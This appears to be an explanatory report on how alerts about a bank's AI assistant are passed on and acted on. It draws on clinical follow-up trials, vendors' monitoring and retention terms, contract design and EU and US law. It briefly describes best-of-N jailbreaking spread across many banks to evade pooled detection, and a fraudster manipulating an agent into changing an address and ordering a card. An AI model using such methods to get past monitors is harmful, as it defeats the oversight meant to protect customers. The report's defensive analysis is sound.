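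A readback only tests understanding. A pilot can correctly repeat an instruction to fly at 8,000 feet and then dial in 6,000. Controllers catch that kind of mistake by watching the aircraft's altitude on their screens. Using the vendor's tool to put another 20 questions to the assistant is a similar check. The bank would benefit from both this check and a readback. If the duty manager has to write "fee answers wrong since last night's model update, blocking overdraft questions", the vendor's analyst can see at once whether he has confused the alert with last week's outage.

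### When sender and recipient are different companies

Inside one company, the sender can usually look up whether the recipient has acted. The monitoring vendor can't see the bank's change log, only a copy of each conversation and whatever the bank reports. So the vendor can confirm that the wrong answers have stopped, but it can't tell whether the bank blocked the questions or customers stopped asking them at three in the morning. It can find out by asking the assistant test questions, if the bank allows it.

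The vendor and the bank also keep separate records. The vendor's system may list an alert as closed because somebody at the bank acknowledged it, while the bank's system has no entry for it. A shared alert number would let either company find the mismatch. The bank may not want to give the vendor details of its customers or decisions, but it could send back a short status, such as "accepted", "acting" or "done".

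Escalation is also harder, because the vendor's timer can page the head of digital services only if the bank has supplied her number and agreed to let an outside company wake her. Otherwise, the vendor can only resend the message to the same inbox.

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient moves between organisations. Wright, Lennox and colleagues (2020) interviewed five practitioners in Australia for *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*. The practitioners described no consistent rule on who must follow up a result or when that responsibility ends. When an emergency department sends a result to the patient's regular doctor, for example, it may be unclear whether the department must do anything more. In a closed loop, the sender stays responsible until the recipient accepts the result, and keeps checking until the recipient has acted.

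When the bank reports the fault to the developer, the bank becomes the sender of that alert. The alert should therefore stay open until the duty manager has tested the repaired model and found that it works, even if the developer says it does.

### Acknowledged every time

*Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (Li, Paoloni and colleagues, 2020) studied an Australian emergency department that made electronic acknowledgement compulsory in August 2013. Radiology reports for patients who had gone home appeared in a list. A doctor opened each report and clicked a button to acknowledge it, which removed it from the list. A doctor who couldn't finish the follow-up could forward the report to a colleague, and it then stayed on the list.

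In April 2013, before the change, doctors acknowledged 71.6% of 553 abnormal reports. In April 2014, they acknowledged all 702. Two emergency physicians from another hospital reviewed the 157 reports that nobody had acknowledged in 2013 and judged 54 of them clinically significant, including one that showed a possible lung tumour.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. For 2013, a researcher searched the patients' records for signs that a doctor had seen the result, and nearly always found them in the discharge summary. For 2014, the evidence was the label that the button produced. A doctor who mentions a fracture in a discharge summary has probably thought about it, but we can be less sure about one who has clicked a button. The hospital also began setting aside time every day for senior doctors to go through the list, which may have helped as much as the software. Li and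 colleagues did not measure whether patients got better care.

Prompt acknowledgement of a test result does not ensure timely follow-up. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at a hospital in Taiwan that required doctors to respond to critical test results within 30 minutes, while laboratory staff monitored the responses. Doctors acknowledged 100% of the results in time and recorded some intervention for 97.6%. But of the 443 patients who had left the hospital before their result arrived, only 58.5% came back within seven days.

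The doctors often hadn't known the patient had gone home, and the notification didn't include a phone number. In January 2020 the hospital added contact details and the patient's location to the notification. It also made a specific team responsible for recalling patients, and let patients look up their results and ask questions online. Over the next 16 months, 88.8% of 1,039 patients returned within seven days. Deaths within 48 hours fell from 8.0% to 1.9%.

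The study compared two periods, the second of which fell during the pandemic, and the hospital changed several things at once. The fall in deaths may partly reflect differences between the patients. The rise in returns is large enough that the new system probably caused much of it, but none of the rise came from better acknowledgement, because acknowledgement was already perfect.

### Trials that measured action

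Several controlled trials have tested whether people do more when they are notified more reliably. Kuperman, Teich and colleagues randomised 192 critical situations among hospital inpatients so that the doctor on duty got an automatic page in about half of them (*Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation*, 1999). Etchells, Adhikari and colleagues texted doctors at two hospitals about dangerous laboratory results and made treatment advice available by smartphone (*Real-time automated paging and decision support for critical laboratory abnormalities*, 2011).

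The largest of these trials is Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues' *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (2023). It covered 11,980 patients at 44 US practices who were overdue for follow-up after an abnormal cancer screening test. Some practices carried on as usual. Others got a reminder in the patient's electronic record, which stayed open until the patient had completed the recommended follow-up. A third group had the same reminder, and patients who were still overdue also got a letter after two weeks and a phone call after four.

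| Trial | What was added | Outcome measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuperman and colleagues | Automatic page to the doctor | Median time until a treatment order | 1.6 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Etchells and colleagues | Text message to the doctor, with advice available | Median share of possible actions completed | 50% | 50% |
| Atlas and colleagues | Reminder in the record | Follow-up completed within 120 days | 22.9% | 22.7% |
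| Atlas and colleagues | Reminder, then a letter and a phone call to the patient | Follow-up completed within 120 days | 22.9% | 31.0% |

Paging made doctors faster in Kuperman and colleagues' trial but did not significantly change adverse events. In Etchells and colleagues' trial, adverse events were more common with the messages switched on, though the difference could be due to chance.

Atlas and colleagues' result is the most informative about closed loops. The reminder alone stayed in place until the work was finished, as a closed loop is supposed to ensure, but it had no measurable effect. Follow-up improved only when the system took a new step after two weeks and again after four. This is decent evidence for escalation, but the escalation went to the patients themselves and may have worked because it bypassed busy doctors. A fourth group, whose patients could also get help with problems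 such as transport and housing, did hardly any better (31.4%).

*Direct notification of cervical cytology results to women improves follow-up*, a Danish randomised trial of notification by letter, also supports telling the people affected. The bank could likewise message every customer who asked about overdrafts that night, which would protect them from unexpected fees even if the developer took a month to repair the model.

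More than two-thirds of the patients in Atlas and colleagues' most successful groups still hadn't completed their follow-up after 120 days. This is partly an artefact, because a later check found that nearly a third of all the patients should not have been in the trial, some because they had already had the follow-up. The rest of the shortfall shows that an alert can pass through every earlier state and still stop at the one that depends on somebody outside the organisation.

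### A programme that changed nothing measurable

Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, tested a broader approach in the US veterans' health system. Teams at 11 medical centres got six months of coaching, software to find patients whose abnormal results had apparently not been followed up, and a menu of possible improvements. In this stepped-wedge randomised trial, the centres started at randomly assigned times, and those still waiting served as a comparison.

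The programme had no detectable effect. Follow-up changed by −0.78 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.88 to 5.31) for results suggesting bowel cancer and by +0.36 points (−5.19 to 5.90) for results suggesting lung cancer. A small benefit is possible, but a gain of more than about six points is unlikely. The researchers designed the trial to detect gains of 11 or 12 points.

This is weak evidence against closed loops, because few of the centres built one. Ten of the 11 made it easier for patients to see their own results, but only four used their records software to help close the loop. None gave clinicians extra time to review results and act on them, although this was one of the options. The pandemic also diverted staff. At the centre with the lowest starting rate of follow-up for bowel cancer results, the rate doubled from 27.8% to 55.6%, but the worst performer in any group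 tends to improve somewhat by chance.

The trial suggests that giving a team data and advice is not enough. Zubkoff and colleagues could not make sure that anyone acted on the measurements, and an alert that nobody has to answer has much the same problem.

### Where loops stay open

White and colleagues' Boston study recorded where each failure happened. Staff had not carried out 75 of the 593 recommended actions, which the paper describes as 1 in 7 but is about 1 in 8. For about 5% of all the recommendations, the failure to act was clinically worrying, typically because a possible new cancer had no follow-up.

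In 43 of the 75 cases (57.3%), everyone had agreed on a plan, but nobody ordered or scheduled it. In 26 cases there was no agreed plan, and in the remaining six the patient cancelled or didn't turn up. The most common failure therefore came between agreeing on a plan and carrying it out, and a system that tracks only acknowledgement would have recorded those cases as complete successes.

Staff completed 76.1% of actions due in a year or more, compared with 87.4% of those due sooner. Staff are likely to forget a task due in 14 months unless something reminds them at the right time, and few organisations have such a reminder. In the survey *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening Test*, only 14.5% of 275 practitioners reported being automatically alerted when a patient was overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cervical result. For the bank, the equivalent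 risk is that staff will forget the linked alerts, such as the promise to write to customers, once the overdraft questions are working again.

### The reflex click

The main objection to compulsory acknowledgement is that people learn to click without thinking. A doctor who has to clear a list before going home can do it fastest by acknowledging every item without reading it. The organisation then has a perfect acknowledgement rate but may be worse off than before, because it can no longer tell which alerts went unread.

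*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did right after opening 616 alerts. They went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of them. After the rest, they stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Most of the alerts were for information only, so moving on quickly was often sensible, and a doctor who knows the patient may not need the record. But even when an alert recommended a test, doctors went straight to the record only 47.1% of the time.

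Instead of an acknowledgement button, Li and colleagues suggest a menu on which doctors select what they will do, such as contacting the patient or taking no further action, so that the hospital can check whether they did it. The duty manager's menu might offer four choices: block overdraft questions, retest within the hour, hand the alert to a named person who has to accept it, or take no action and give a reason.

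Managers can also start choosing from a menu without thinking, especially if "no action" is the quickest choice. Requiring a typed reason for "no action" makes it slower to choose. Checking the pattern of choices also helps, since a manager who selects "no action" for 38 alerts out of 40 is either getting bad alerts or not reading them. Even a recorded decision may not be carried out, as with the 43 agreed plans that White and colleagues reported. For its simplest responses, the bank can prevent this by making the menu choice trigger the action. If selecting "block overdraft questions" also blocks them, the duty manager can't forget to do it.

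Checking a sample of closed alerts, as the bank's auditor might, also catches people who click through everything, but only afterwards. Sending fewer alerts deals more directly with the cause, which is overload. Primary care doctors in the US veterans' system reported an average of 63 alerts a day in a survey summarised by PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency. Most said this was more than they could manage, so clicking by reflex is a fairly rational response. Six of the centres in Zubkoff and colleagues' trial tried to cut low-value notifications, with no overall improvement, so the benefit of sending fewer alerts is plausible but unproven.

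A closed loop makes each alert more work, so the bank has a practical reason to cut alerts before introducing one. If deciding, acting and recording take five minutes per alert, 40 alerts a night would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the timers would generate more pages whenever the duty manager fell behind. If only four of the 40 need a decision, those four would take 20 minutes, and the other 36 could go into a morning report that needs no acknowledgement.

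## Which company should watch when a model is sold through others?

A closed loop only helps with alerts that reach the bank. The host platform and the developer may also scan the assistant's conversations, and the bank may never hear what they find. How much each company sees depends largely on how the bank bought the model, so deciding which company should watch has to start with finding out what each one can see.

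### Four routes to a model

Businesses get access to a language model in four main ways. Employees can use the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. The business's software can connect directly to the developer's API (an interface for other software), or it can connect through a host platform, as the bank's does. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the business can download them and run the model itself.

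Developers see the most in their own apps. OpenAI says its staff may review flagged content in its apps and may then warn the user or restrict the account. The developer sees nothing when customers run a model from downloaded weights. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* makes customers who download a model responsible for how it handles data, so nobody monitors the model unless the customer arranges it.

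The other two routes differ by company. The table below summarises the companies' own documentation, most of it from autumn 2026: OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Microsoft's privacy page for Azure, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for running other companies' models. "Not stated" means the answer isn't in these documents.

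| Route | What the monitors scan | Who may read it | How long it stays | Who can opt out | Who gets the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | Users' conversations | OpenAI's staff, if flagged | Consumer terms apply | Zero retention is for business customers | OpenAI, which may warn the user |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and responses | OpenAI's staff | Up to 30 days, or longer if law or safety requires | Customers OpenAI approves | OpenAI. Customer: not stated, except under a new system described below |
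| Anthropic's API | Prompts and responses | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | 30 days for the most capable models, up to 2 years if flagged | Customers on request, but rarely for the most capable models | Anthropic. Customer: not stated, except under a new system described below |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | AWS staff, if flagged | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 | AWS, which may email the customer. Developer: gets no content, scores not stated |
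| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Prompts and responses | Not stated | Up to 30 days, flagged traffic only | Eligible customers on request | Same as above |
| Azure: OpenAI models | All traffic at once, samples later | Microsoft's staff, if flagged | Not stated | Customers Microsoft approves | Microsoft, which emails the customer if it confirms abuse. Developer: gets no content |
| Azure: Claude | Prompts and responses | Anthropic's staff, if flagged | 30 days for the most capable models | As with Anthropic's API | Anthropic. Customer: not stated |
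| Google Cloud: Claude Fable, recent GPT models | All traffic | Google's staff, if flagged | Up to 30 days | Customers the developer approves | Google, which may contact the customer. Developer: accounts conflict |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Prompts and responses | Google's staff, if flagged | Up to 90 days, flagged prompts only | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default | Google, which may contact the customer |
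| Downloaded weights | Whatever the customer sets up | The customer's staff | The customer decides | Does not apply | The customer |

An opt-out is rarely complete. Under zero data retention, OpenAI stores no prompts or responses except images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate severe risks. On Azure, customers with "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from storage and human review, but automated review may continue, and Microsoft may ask them to accept human review if it detects severe or repeated abuse.

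Some entries are less certain than they look. Microsoft gives no retention period for the prompts its staff may read. A Microsoft employee wrote on the forum Microsoft Q&A (2025) that the period was up to 30 days, but that answer is almost two years old. Anthropic writes that by default it keeps conversations only for its most capable models, yet the "standard" setting in its customer console is 30-day retention.

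Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what happens to customer data when Claude is used on Google Cloud. Google Cloud writes that customers must share their Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the same data stays in Google's cloud. Google mentions that model providers run automated tools on the logs, so Anthropic's software may examine them without moving them, but a bank would have to ask to be sure.

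### Changing the model can change the reader

An engineer at the bank who switches from an OpenAI model to Claude on Azure may not realize that the switch also changes who reads the flagged conversations. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models, and its staff review the flags. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service and reviews the flagged content, even when the service runs on Azure's computers.

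InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and says one client, a large bank, did not allow Claude through Azure. The complaint was about both where Anthropic processes the data and who controls it. This is one anonymous remark, but Azure still offers Claude only with worldwide or US processing, so the obstacle remains.

The terms also change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and responses to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. The security research firm Securosis complained that the platform had lost its neutrality and become a "passthrough". The models had been on Bedrock for three days when AWS withdrew them, after Anthropic cited a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). By October, AWS was keeping the data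 itself and no longer sharing it with developers, so a bank's June record of who could read its traffic would have been out of date.

The October terms still leave a gap. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with developers, which could have shown them that misuse was rising without exposing any conversations. The newer version doesn't mention this, so it is unclear whether AWS still shares them.

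### Nobody in the table is looking for the wrong fee

These monitors look mainly for breaches of the companies' usage rules, such as fraud, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. An assistant that wrongly tells a customer that an overdraft fee no longer applies breaks none of those rules, so every scanner in the table could work perfectly and still miss the error. Only the monitoring vendor's tool, which has the bank's list of fees, would catch it.

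Providers that monitor for abuse also treat the bank as a possible offender. When AWS finds a potential violation, it may ask the customer how it uses the service, and Google may contact a customer "for clarification". These messages are not designed to warn the bank that its own customers are at risk, although one may be the first sign that someone has stolen the bank's login details.

AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers handle those on their own side. The overdraft error doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the bank's software and Bedrock both work as intended and the fault is in a third company's model.

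### Patterns, consequences and purpose

A developer that can pool its customers' traffic can see patterns that no single customer can. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of working. After 300 independent attempts, the attacker has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^300). If the attacker spreads the attempts evenly over 30 banks, the developer can see all 300, while each bank sees only ten strange messages, which are easy to dismiss.

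That advantage shrinks when the developer sells through platforms that don't share their traffic with it. If the attacker divides his 300 attempts equally between the developer's API and three such platforms, each of the four companies sees only 75. None of them can see the full pattern unless they share what they saw, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to.

The bank sees the consequences in calls from customers who ran up charges and in the refunds in its accounts. But it can't tell whether 40 other banks have the same problem, or what the developer changed last night.

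A host platform may store every conversation without knowing the purpose of any of them. A hundred prompts about how thieves get past a card security check could come from a criminal or from a bank's fraud team writing training material. The platform's staff can't tell which from the logs, but they can ask the bank.

### Agents and other companies' tools

Each task the bank's assistant performs can involve another company. Suppose it changes addresses through one vendor's tool and orders cards through another's. A fraudster who has a customer's password persuades the assistant to change the address and then order a replacement card. Each request looks ordinary to the vendor that receives it. Only someone who can see that both were made on the same account within a few minutes has reason to suspect fraud.

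Retention terms also apply only to particular services. Many tools connect to models through a common standard called MCP. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside company's MCP server falls under that company's retention policy. Anthropic excludes its own MCP connector from zero data retention, and notes that websites may keep records of the pages its model fetches. A tool vendor could therefore have copies of the bank's customers' details in its logs even if the bank has a strict contract with the developer.

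*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that some risks arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until the customer uses the system. Tests by the address vendor and the card maker could both pass, because the weakness is in the combination. Agents may also recruit other AI systems, some of which may be untrustworthy.

The bank chose the tools, so it is the natural company to combine the vendors' records, but it needs a way to match them. Even one request for Claude through Azure has two reference numbers, one from each company. Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they need support, so that staff can find the request in both systems. An assistant that calls three tools could easily generate five or six numbers. The bank should therefore attach one number of its own to everything the assistant does for a customer in a conversation, and ask each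 vendor to store it.

### The case for leaving it to the deployer

The bank can tell whether an answer is correct because it has the fee list, the customer's account and the complaints made to the call centre. It can also block overdraft questions within minutes. It chose to offer the assistant to customers and earns money from doing so. If the bank monitors the assistant, no other company has to read its customers' conversations, so this position is the easiest to reconcile with privacy.

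Some contracts already make customers partly responsible for monitoring. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. Anthropic recommends that Claude customers on Azure log their activity for at least 30 days so they can investigate problems.

The position works well for the overdraft alert but badly for an attack spread over 30 banks. It also assumes a capable deployer. A large bank can pay for a monitoring vendor and overnight staff, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes deployers as often smaller and less technically capable than developers. A credit union with 20 employees could use the same model and have nobody to read the dashboard. A deployer also cannot be the only watcher when the misuse comes from its own staff or from someone using its stolen login details.

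### The case for leaving it to the developer

The developer can fix a fault in a model once for everybody and can also notice rare faults sooner. Suppose an update produces a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A bank with 2,000 conversations a day would see one about every five days and might think it was a fluke. A developer that pooled conversations from 200 such banks would see about 40 a day.

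But the developer would have to recognise the answers as wrong. It could do so if the model started helping people to steal card details, since that is wrong at every bank, but the bank would have to tell it that a fee the model quoted as £5 is actually £15. For ordinary mistakes, the developer's advantage depends on reports from deployers.

The developer can also see only what its contracts and platforms allow. If the bank uses an OpenAI model on Azure, OpenAI has no access to the conversations, so it can't monitor them. Making OpenAI responsible would mean either changing those terms or giving it a duty it can't perform.

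### Who may read a customer's conversations?

Banks, hospitals and law firms have promised their clients confidentiality, and those promises are harder to keep when a developer stores conversations for safety. A thief could also steal the stored conversations, or a court could order the developer to disclose them.

The objection became urgent on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. Anthropic argued that software can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Microsoft responded by restricting its own use of Claude Fable 5, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

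If the bank has 2,000 conversations a day, a developer that keeps all of them for 30 days stores about 60,000 at any time. If it keeps only the one in a thousand that software flags, it stores about 60. Keeping fewer is much less intrusive, but the developer then can't detect an attack made up of requests that each looked harmless.

Both developers have since offered a compromise, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented as a point of rivalry. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to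 decide whether to restrict the customer.

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced something similar. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of conversations in the customer's own cloud account for serious misuse and stolen login details, and sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and with a body whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies one of them as Munish Kumar Sharma of Wells Fargo, who praised the split in which the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic chose the testimonials, so they show what large banks wanted, but not whether the system works.

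These designs answer most of the privacy objection, because a developer can search for patterns without its employees reading anything. If each bank's data is kept separate, the developer can't easily connect an attack across 30 banks, but it could still compare the categories of alert it receives. OpenAI plans to receive such signals, while Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it will.

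They also change who has to read the flags. Under Anthropic's system, a flag about the bank's assistant goes to the bank, and no one at Anthropic has to look at it. That removes the problem of two recipients, but if the flag goes to the inbox of a dissolved team, nobody else may notice it. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores a flag. OpenAI would at least know that severe alerts kept coming from the same customer, so its design seems safer on this point, provided someone at OpenAI has the job of noticing.

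### Dividing the duty by knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that each company's responsibility should depend on what it contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The regulated firm, here the bank, would still have the main responsibility. Microsoft, which runs one of the large host platforms, funded the research, though the argument would give such companies more responsibility.

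The principle is appealing because it seems unfair to blame the bank for a fault that only the developer could have known about. It also fits the privacy objection, since a company that has agreed not to see the conversations takes on less of the duty to watch them.

Responsibility is hard to assign when one company has the knowledge and another has the control. The paper cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a company can sensibly be held accountable only if it has both. No company has both for the overdraft error as a whole. Assigning one job each to the bank's duty manager and the developer's engineer mostly solves this, because the bank's examples give the engineer the knowledge she lacks. Dividing the blame between companies would not help a night analyst decide whether to read an alert.

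If responsibility depends on what a company knows, a company could also reduce its duty by knowing less. A platform might choose not to scan for stolen login details, for example, so that it can't be blamed for failing to act on them. Holding companies responsible for what they could reasonably have known, as well as what they did know, would remove most of this incentive. But it raises the privacy question again, because the developer could reasonably have known a great deal if it had insisted on reading everything.

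### Joint responsibility

Another way to deal with a company that prefers not to know is to make the bank, the platform and the developer each liable for the whole loss. A customer could then claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies would divide the loss among themselves. The customer wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

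Suppose a check on the host platform would cost £50,000 a year and prevent £200,000 a year in customer losses. If the platform pays only 10% of those losses, the check saves it £20,000, so it won't run it. The check becomes well worth paying for if the platform might have to cover all the losses. This is the best argument for joint responsibility, especially for a platform that holds the logs but has little other reason to look at them.

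The effect weakens if the platform can recover 90% of the money from the other companies, because the check then saves it only £20,000 again. Large companies would also try to write such terms into their contracts, probably at the expense of smaller ones. Each company might still leave the check to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Joint responsibility also conflicts with privacy. A company that might have to pay for any harm has a reason to inspect everything, so three companies' software could end up reading the bank's customers' conversations. Joint responsibility would probably also send more copies of each alert to more inboxes at the bank.

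None of the four positions suits every alert. The bank should watch for wrong answers and for odd combinations of actions across its tools. Whichever company can pool traffic, the developer or the platform, should watch for attacks spread over many of its customers. Anything unassigned should fall to the bank, because it deals directly with the bank's customers and can switch the assistant off. Joint responsibility makes more sense as a rule for compensating customers than as a way to decide who reads an alert.

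### What a contract has to settle

The standard terms cover how long companies keep data in more detail than how quickly they must pass on an alert. AWS emails its queries to the address on the customer's account, warns customers to keep that address current and monitored, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. Microsoft also emails customers when it confirms abuse, and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before suspending them, except in severe or repeated cases. None of the monitoring documents in the table gives either side a deadline in hours.

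The address on the account may well belong to the engineer who opened it three years ago and has since left. If so, AWS could send a query, get no answer and cut off the assistant, and the bank would learn of the alert only when the assistant stopped working. The easiest improvement for the bank is to replace that address with one that pages the security duty officer.

A contract for the bank's assistant could include terms like these. The deadlines are illustrative.

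| What happens | Who tells whom | Deadline | Who may suspend what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seems to be using the bank's stolen login details | Platform or developer pages the bank's security duty officer | 15 minutes | Either company may disable the stolen login at once |
| An attack appears at several banks | Developer or platform warns each bank, without naming the others | 4 hours | Developer may block the method. Each bank may block its own users |
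| The assistant quotes wrong fees | Bank pages the developer's engineer on call | 1 hour | Bank may block the topic. Developer may restore the previous version |
| The developer plans an update | Developer tells the bank's model risk analyst | 10 working days before | Bank may stay on the old version while it tests |
| The bank itself may have broken the rules | Platform writes to the bank's compliance team and pages the duty officer | 5 working days to reply, except in severe cases | Platform may suspend the part of the service concerned |

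The contract should state which details an alert must include. An alert that reports only "a severe violation" is useless unless the bank can find the conversation, so alerts need at least a time and a reference number. Under a system like OpenAI's, the bank would have the full alert and the developer would have only its category, so the contract should also specify when the bank must share more. OpenAI leaves that decision to the customer, who may want to share details to appeal.

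When an alert passes through several companies, their deadlines add up. If the monitoring vendor, the bank and the platform each have four hours to pass it on, the alert can take 12 hours to reach the developer without anyone breaking the contract. For urgent alerts, it would be better to set one deadline for reaching the developer, or to let the first company that sees the problem contact the developer directly.

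The contract should define the power to suspend most carefully. If the platform can only switch off the bank's whole account, a mistake will cut off every customer, so the platform will hesitate over an uncertain alert. It can act on weaker evidence if it can disable a single login or tool. The contract should also say who can switch the service back on, since the worst damage in OpenAI's test came after a restart.

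Some terms take effect without a negotiator seeing them. On Google Cloud, a user with the right permission can accept the monitoring terms for a project in the console, on behalf of the whole organisation. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, that acceptance counts as the customer's instruction to store prompts, though Google promises 30 days' notice before extending the terms to a product already on general release. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*, a setting applies only in the region where the customer made it, so a bank that chose zero retention for its servers in Ireland would have to choose it separately for Frankfurt.

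A large bank can negotiate over most of this, but the credit union with 20 employees has to accept the standard terms. Anthropic's consultation with more than 100 companies drew heavily on very large ones. Smaller firms could ask a trade body to negotiate alert terms for all of them, much as the security chiefs of the big US banks worked through their own trade body. Until then, the credit union can control which address receives the platform's emails, who reads them, and whether that person is allowed to switch the assistant off.

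## What do laws and codes require of developers and deployers?

So far, the law does little to make suppliers pass alerts on to a credit union that can't negotiate its contract. The AI-specific duties in force in December 2026 mostly concern rare, severe incidents and fall on the developers of the largest models. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to put competent people in charge of watching an AI system, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Neither the AI Act nor the new laws in California and New York require anyone to read the bank's alert about overdraft fees.

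### What applies now

| Rule | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50: tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider of the system | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55: report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Developer | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26: human oversight, cooperation by suppliers, monitoring by deployers | Provider, supplier, deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit checks, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
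| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73: monitoring and incident reports by providers | Provider | Formally in force since August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act: report critical safety incidents | Developer | From 1 January 2027 |
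| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Deployers and their suppliers | Voluntary |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards.

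Articles 72 and 73 keep their original start date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus delayed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and these articles are in Chapter IX. But they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections. The most natural reading is that there are no systems for them to apply to before December 2027.

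Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the date the provider first sold that type and model. The high-risk rules might therefore not cover a credit tool that a bank buys in 2029 if another bank bought the same tool in 2027. Many such tools use a language model that someone else keeps updating, and the recitals don't settle whether a new model version is a significant change in design.

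### Who is the provider?

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider is often not the company that trained the model. If the bank builds an assistant on the developer's model and puts its own brand on it, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of that assistant.

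Suppose the bank also lends in Ireland, where the AI Act applies. A software firm uses the developer's model to build an assistant that assesses overdraft applications, and sells the finished product to the bank under the firm's own name. The software firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the developer is a supplier.

The Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not answering questions about fees. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify systems mainly by the purpose the provider has stated. The same model could therefore power both a high-risk assistant and an ordinary one in the same app.

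### The chain for a high-risk system

The duties begin at the design stage. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it, including by noticing anomalies, overriding an answer and stopping it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the deployer to supply those people, who need competence, training, authority and support. The bank's night analyst, who can't switch anything off, would not meet this standard. The bank also has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the bank has to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities.

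Under the Act, a bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law is considered to have fulfilled its monitoring duty. This provision refers only to monitoring, so the duties to suspend the system and inform others appear to remain.

Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Most of the platforms and developers in the bank's market keep conversations for 30 days or less. If the bank relies on their copies, the evidence may be gone by the time an authority asks for it.

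The provider must look for problems itself as well as rely on the bank to report them. Article 72 requires it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for credit systems. Spain's AI agency has already published its own guide. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes the monitoring system the guide recommends, which includes automated alerts, displays for the people responsible for surveillance and basic training for supervisors.

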